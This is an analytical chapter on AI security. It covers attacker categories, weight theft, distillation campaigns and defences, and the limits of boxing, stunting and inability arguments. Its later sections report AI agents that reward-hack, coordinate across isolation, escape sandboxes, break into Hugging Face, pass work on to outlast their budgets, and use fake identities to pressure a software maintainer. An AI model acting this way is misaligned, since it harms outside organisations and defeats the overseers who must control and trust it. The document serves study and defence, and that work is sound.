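A company that cannot rely on an upload limit has to keep attackers away from the weights. The protection it needs depends on who the attacker is. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five categories by the people, time and money available to the attacker.

| Category | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
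| 2. Opportunistic professionals | 1 capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

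RAND puts insiders in the third category, although they have far less money than a crime syndicate, because it thinks defending against them takes a similar investment.

Each category has a matching security level. A company at level 3 can probably stop attackers in the first three categories. Like the design basis threat for nuclear plants, each level describes the attacker a defence should beat. To decide what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 kinds of attack and estimated how feasible each was for each category of attacker. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states.

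The estimates are for a single operation, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts. RAND believes that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year.

RAND also warns against judging a state by the cost of developing an attack from scratch. An outsider might spend $500,000 to find or buy one serious software flaw. A state agency that already has the flaw can use it again for much less. The budgets in the table are for a specific operation, and attackers in the top two categories also have infrastructure that the state has already paid for.

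The 2026 report on algorithmic insights keeps the same five attackers and defines five new security levels for protecting methods. Experts consulted for it considered some routes, including exposed passwords and leaks by former employees, feasible even for amateurs. Those attacks succeed mainly because the defender made a mistake, and the attacker's budget matters little.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) develops the highest of RAND's original levels, which it describes as security that "could plausibly thwart" the top category of attack. Its first version focuses on measures that companies must plan years in advance, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. The physical requirements draw on US government rules for rooms that hold classified information. A company that waits to start until an attacker with a billion-dollar budget is interested in its model will probably not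 meet them in time.

### The attackers a company leaves out

Anthropic's May 2025 standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that specifically target the company, along with about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can develop new kinds of attack. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", people who have or can request access to the systems that process the model's weights. It therefore covers roughly RAND's first three categories, except for the insiders best placed to steal a model.

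Anthropic excluded the strongest outside attackers on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. This is reasonable if the thief keeps the model, but less reassuring if a state passes the weights on or loses them to someone else, because a weaker group could then use a model it could never have stolen.

### What $168 buys

RAND's categories are based on the assumption that money, people and skill go together. In 2024, an attacker with $1,000 and a few days could be expected to have only an amateur's skill. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who helped design the categories as lead author of RAND's 2024 report, expects AI to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. That would weaken the assumption.

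AISI published strong evidence for the warning on 1 December 2026. Kovacs (2026) reported the next day, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. The network was well secured and had no deliberately planted weakness. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never beaten the network.

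At that price, $1,000 pays for five runs and $10,000 for 59. The amateur's budget in RAND's table now pays for several attempts that need original security research, which the category was not meant to cover. RAND's point about states also applies to anyone who uses the model, because OpenAI has already paid to develop its skill and the user pays only the small cost of running it.

The test does not show that anyone can steal from an AI company for $168, because three conditions made the attack cheaper by an amount the test did not measure. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, which an ordinary customer would have to get past. No defenders were watching the network or trying to remove the intruder. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

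The experts in RAND's 2026 study thought that tampering with hardware before it reached a company would be much harder for attackers in the lowest two categories, because it takes physical access, contacts in manufacturing or a lasting presence on the ground. A cheap AI model provides none of these. Budgets may therefore remain a useful guide to attacks on hardware and buildings but become a poor guide to attacks through software.

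Defenders can buy the same help. A company that spends $168 to test its own network, and fixes what the model finds, increases its capacity at very little cost. It still has to repair every serious weakness before an attacker finds one, and it benefits most if it gets the new model first. If both sides can use the model, a 2024 table of budgets no longer shows which is stronger.

### Copying a model from its answers

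An attacker can also copy a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many prompts, collects its answers and trains another model to imitate them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it without permission, although the copy usually performs significantly worse than the original.

An upload limit barely affects distillation because it has to let through the answers the company sells. If an answer averages 1,000 words, or about 6,000 bytes, 16 million answers total 96 GB. That is about a twentieth of the size of the 2-terabyte model, and all of it leaves as ordinary traffic.

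Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fake accounts. MiniMax allegedly collected over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

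Anthropic was confident about who was responsible, citing technical records and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also competes with the three companies it accused and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies reached it through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Bans can slow the search for a jailbreak, but they are weak here because the attacker does not need to keep any particular account. Even at $10 each, 24,000 accounts would cost $240,000, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4.

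The campaigns continued after Anthropic's announcement. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest known attack of this kind, involving 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might make, so a daily per-account limit low enough to stop the attack would have interfered with ordinary use.

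Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts that all target one ability. It has also tightened identity checks for the types of account that attackers exploited most, including education, security research and start-up accounts. Better checks could lower the cap on an attacker's accounts by making each new one harder to get. Detection has to be quick because attackers keep the answers they collected before a ban.

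### A defence that depends on the number of questions

Developers can also change a model's answers so that an imitator learns less from them. *Antidistillation sampling* describes one such defence, in which the model picks words that are likely to harm the imitator's training. The paper reports that this reduced an imitator's accuracy by about 40 percent and the original model's by 20 percent.

Their test allowed the attacker to ask each question only once. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, repeated it with 5,231 school maths problems and allowed more queries. At the three weakest of the five defence strengths they tried, an attacker who could send twice as many queries as there were problems recovered almost all the lost accuracy, because the extra queries let the attacker ask again when an answer was wrong. Even with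 one query per problem, cleaning up the answers before training undid much of the damage.

A stronger setting does not solve the problem, because it also spoils more answers for honest customers. They have to ask again, so any limit on queries must allow for repeats. If a correct answer took two tries on average, an attacker with 5,231 problems could send 10,462 queries without asking more often than an honest customer would. Libon and colleagues estimated how many tries honest customers would need and gave the attacker the same allowance. At the stronger settings, this allowance let the attacker recover nearly all the lost accuracy.

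Some services also let a customer write the beginning of the model's answer, and supplying just one word raised the imitator's accuracy by about another five percentage points. Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6. Developers can remove such a feature for everyone at once, whereas a query limit applies to each account separately.

Libon and colleagues tested one defence on small models and did not look for the strongest attack, so other defences might do better. Even so, their result means that any claim of protection is incomplete unless it states how many queries it covers. A developer who knows that number still has to stop an attacker from exceeding it with extra accounts.

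## An AI system as the attacker: whether its capacity has a cap

An AI system can also be the attacker, rather than a target or a tool for human attackers. It doesn't need to be malicious. A program trained to get the highest score on a test might break into the computer that marks the test because that raises the score.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research, argues that a system that searches for ways to reach its goal strains every safeguard, and that the strain grows with its ability. As a claim about L_max, the argument runs as follows:

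1. A capable system searches through many ways to reach its goal, including some that its designers never considered.
2. Some of those ways lead through a safeguard, and the system takes one if it serves the goal best.
3. A more capable system finds more of them, so L_max rises with ability.
4. Designers who are less capable than the system cannot estimate L_max in advance, so they can't know that C exceeds it.

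Yudkowsky concludes that a safeguard should only be a backup. The main protection should be a system that does not search for harmful routes, even if its designers expect such a search to find nothing.

### Does the strain grow without limit?

The claim that AI systems search beyond what their designers intended began as theory. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined people using the signal to train the agent, but it would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI would need unlimited computing, so nobody can build it, but real systems now do similar things. OpenAI describes an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that had to publish a post with a particular time on it. The website offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the machine's clock.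 It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

Whether a system uses such a route depends on its goals, and Yudkowsky accepts that a system with the right goals would not be an adversary. The argument therefore concerns what safeguards would have to stop if training fails, and it does not show how often that will happen.

L_max could also rise forever and still stay below a fixed capacity C. If it went from 100 to 150, then 175, then 187.5, halving the distance to 200 each time, a defence that withstands 200 would never fail. The argument holds only if L_max eventually exceeds C, and more ability does not guarantee that, because a very simple safeguard might have no flaws left to find.

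The difficulty is knowing that no flaws are left. Suppose a program checks a 20-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. There are about 2 × 10^28 possible passwords, far too many to try. But the program takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right, so an attacker who measures the delay can find each letter in turn, with at most 26 × 20 = 520 guesses. Even if network delays forced the attacker to repeat each guess a million times, the total would be only 520 million. The designer's estimate of C was correct for blind guessing, but it was wrong by a factor of more than 10^19 for an attacker who can time the program's replies.

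### What physics limits

Some loads have a cap that intelligence cannot raise. A more intelligent program guessing an encryption key cannot make the same computer perform more operations, though it may find a method that needs fewer, as Claude did with some ciphers.

| Limit | What it caps | What a capable system might still find |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | The number of operations | A method that needs fewer, or someone else's computers |
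| Bandwidth | The amount of data sent | A shorter message that is enough, or another channel |
| Time | The number of steps before someone stops the system | A way to pass unfinished work to another copy |

Physics does not cap an AI system's ability to find a route that the designer missed. Available computing power limits how long the system can search, but nobody knows how much searching is enough to find one. If one agent has 1 chance in 1,000 of finding such a route, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent agents finds one is about 63 percent. If the agents can communicate, they can all use a route that one of them finds.

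### Stunting, boxing and bounded tasks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses two ways to cap an AI system's capacity. Stunting limits the system's intelligence or its information, for example by running it on slow hardware with little memory. Boxing limits its contact with the world through physical barriers and restrictions on what it can send out.

Bostrom recognised that a system stunted enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful, while a slightly more capable one might find a way to improve itself. Withholding information is also unreliable, because a capable system may infer a great deal from a few facts. Developers also have a commercial reason not to stunt their systems, since customers pay for ability.

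Boxing, which restricts an AI system's contact with the outside world, gives a more measurable cap. A system that can send only 20 bits has 2^20 possible messages, or about a million, and its owners could in principle consider the effect of each one beforehand. A 1,000-word reply takes about 6,000 bytes, which allows up to 2^48,000 possible messages, far too many for anyone to check. Yudkowsky considers something like the 20-bit system the most plausible kind of box, but doubts that even this would work. Data may also leave by a route the limit doesn't cover. Computers give off radio waves, for example, and researchers have made ordinary computers use them to send data to a phone.

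A boxed AI, one confined to an isolated system, may also get out by persuading a person to release it. Yudkowsky has played a boxed AI in typed conversations with volunteers and persuaded some of them to let it out. The conversations remain secret, so they are weak evidence about what persuaded the volunteers, but they do show that the barrier depends partly on whether the person guarding it can be persuaded.

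Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes getting the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services. Each would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited resources and time. A system trained to finish a small job with few resources has little reason to make long-term plans. This approach seems more practical than stunting because it limits each job without limiting how well the system does it. However, it requires that the systems not collude to get around their separate limits. Drexler thought designers could prevent this, partly by using systems that differ from one another and restricting how they communicate.

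### Showing that a model is too weak

A developer doesn't have to impose a cap if the model is unable to cause the harm. Joshua Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument in a 2024 paper on how developers could justify their models' safety. To make this argument, the developer tests the model under conditions that favour its success and shows that it still can't cause the harm.

Company safety frameworks build on the same idea. According to *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a company identifies which abilities it would be unprepared to handle safely. It then sets thresholds, and a model that crosses one triggers stronger security or other safeguards. Below the threshold, the company is in effect relying on the model's inability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks,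 more than twice as many as at the start of that year.

The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, because tests are imperfect. Suppose an attack requires an ability of 100 and tests put the model at 70, with a standard error of 10. If the errors are random, the chance that the model can carry out the attack is about 1 in 740.

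But the errors may not be random. Apollo Research (2026) warns that recent models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which could make the results unreliable. Under the code, developers should also watch for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse than it can. If the model in the example can deliberately score 40 points below its ability, a 30-point margin is too small.

The strongest models are becoming too good at hacking for an inability argument to hold. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI thought its upcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls. GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, so an inability argument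 about hacking would be very hard to defend for that model. Its safety has to come from safeguards or the model's own behaviour.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. They reject the assumption that more intelligence brings more danger, because the damage a system can do depends on its power, which people can limit. For example, a purchasing agent with a $500 card limit can spend at most $500 on that card, however intelligent it is.

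Narayanan and Kapoor list many ways to impose such limits, including auditing and monitoring a system, giving it only the permissions it needs, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They expect that people and organisations will mostly keep control, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They also expect organisations to grant power slowly, after a system has proved reliable where mistakes matter less.

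AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both points, arguing that advanced AI will spread faster than they expect and that control isn't enough unless the system's goals are also right.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether a capable system can gain power that nobody gave it. If the bank enforces the $500 limit, it is a good cap unless the agent can find another card number, persuade an employee to pay, or combine its allowance with those of a thousand other agents.

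### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking. It intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, and it gave each a limited computing budget.

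About 1,200 of the agents communicated with one another, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 records of agents' work. Because the records were so long, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though about 5 percent of the agents involved were copies of that model. They found mistakes in its analysis and expect that others remain.

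The separation between agents failed first. All the agents could reach a server that supplied software packages, and on 8 July some began using it to leave messages. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The cap on each agent's computing budget then no longer limited the group as a whole. One agent running low on budget passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and far more budget left, and the new agent went on to assign work to hundreds of others. Some agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but give the others useful information.

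If n agents each have a budget of B and work separately, no single attack can use more than B. If they pool their work, the cap rises towards n × B, so 1,200 agents could use up to 1,200 times as much. The actual gain was certainly smaller, because agents duplicated work and sometimes undid one another's changes. Wijk and colleagues still think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. An inability argument based on testing one agent would not have covered this.

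The restriction on internet access failed too. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and two days later one of them found working Hugging Face passwords left exposed online and posted them for the others. On 11 July the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI says that in under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access in several others.

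OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop them. On 27 June an alert led staff to a previous message board, but the staff let the test continue. In early July the company found that agents had taken over the package server. It rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day the agents got back onto the internet by another route.

### What stopped the agents

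The agents' runs could still be ended. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs before their budgets ran out. An agent cannot continue once its process stops, but what it has written may remain. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material left by the earlier ones and used it to regain administrator access to the package server.

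Hugging Face's control over its own systems also eventually worked. The company cut off access on 13 July, and some of the remaining agents' passwords stopped working. By then, the agents had copied four private code repositories.

The agents had not found a general way to fool the test's scoring system by 13 July, but within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They did not rely on these answers because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI had not included that check, so the answers would have earned full marks. Much of the agents' later effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into getting past the check they wrongly expected.

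The incident supports Yudkowsky's claim that searching strains safeguards, but ability was only part of the cause. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, roughly the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. Task difficulty mattered even more. The 198 of 898 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so each was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a task that had been solved. A more capable model might have solved some of them properly and had less reason to look elsewhere.

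In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven attackers out of 700, and in July a single agent found the passwords that all the others needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had not limited the agents' power very well, since thousands of agents shared one server and nobody stopped the test after the first alert. Still, the agents used their permission to install software to take control of another company's computers, so limiting the power people gave them did not stop them from gaining more.

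OpenAI has since tightened those limits. It now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet directly or through other systems, and puts two separate layers of network isolation around them. If each layer failed independently once in 100 times, both would fail together once in 10,000. That figure holds only for accidents, because an agent that gets through one layer can keep that access while it works on the other. OpenAI therefore also needs to notice the first breach quickly. It says its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

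### What the UK institute changed

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes its own incident from the same month. In ten of 122 runs of a hacking test, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

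In this case AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to measure what the models could do under realistic conditions, so no agent broke out of its test environment. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved, so the estimate of L_max was out of date. An alert about unusual data transfers revealed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour.

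AISI is adding detailed network controls to its hacking tests, and staff must justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. Test designers must assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance how far it could get. They will also check that each task has a legitimate solution, because some agents had received instructions that made the task look impossible.

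Other testers have found the same gap. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Irregular mistakenly left internet access open in a few of its tests, and that some models then attacked real systems.

Not all newer models behave better. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. When AISI replayed its own incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. They also wrote more often that they were being tested, so the lower attack rate may not carry over to real use.
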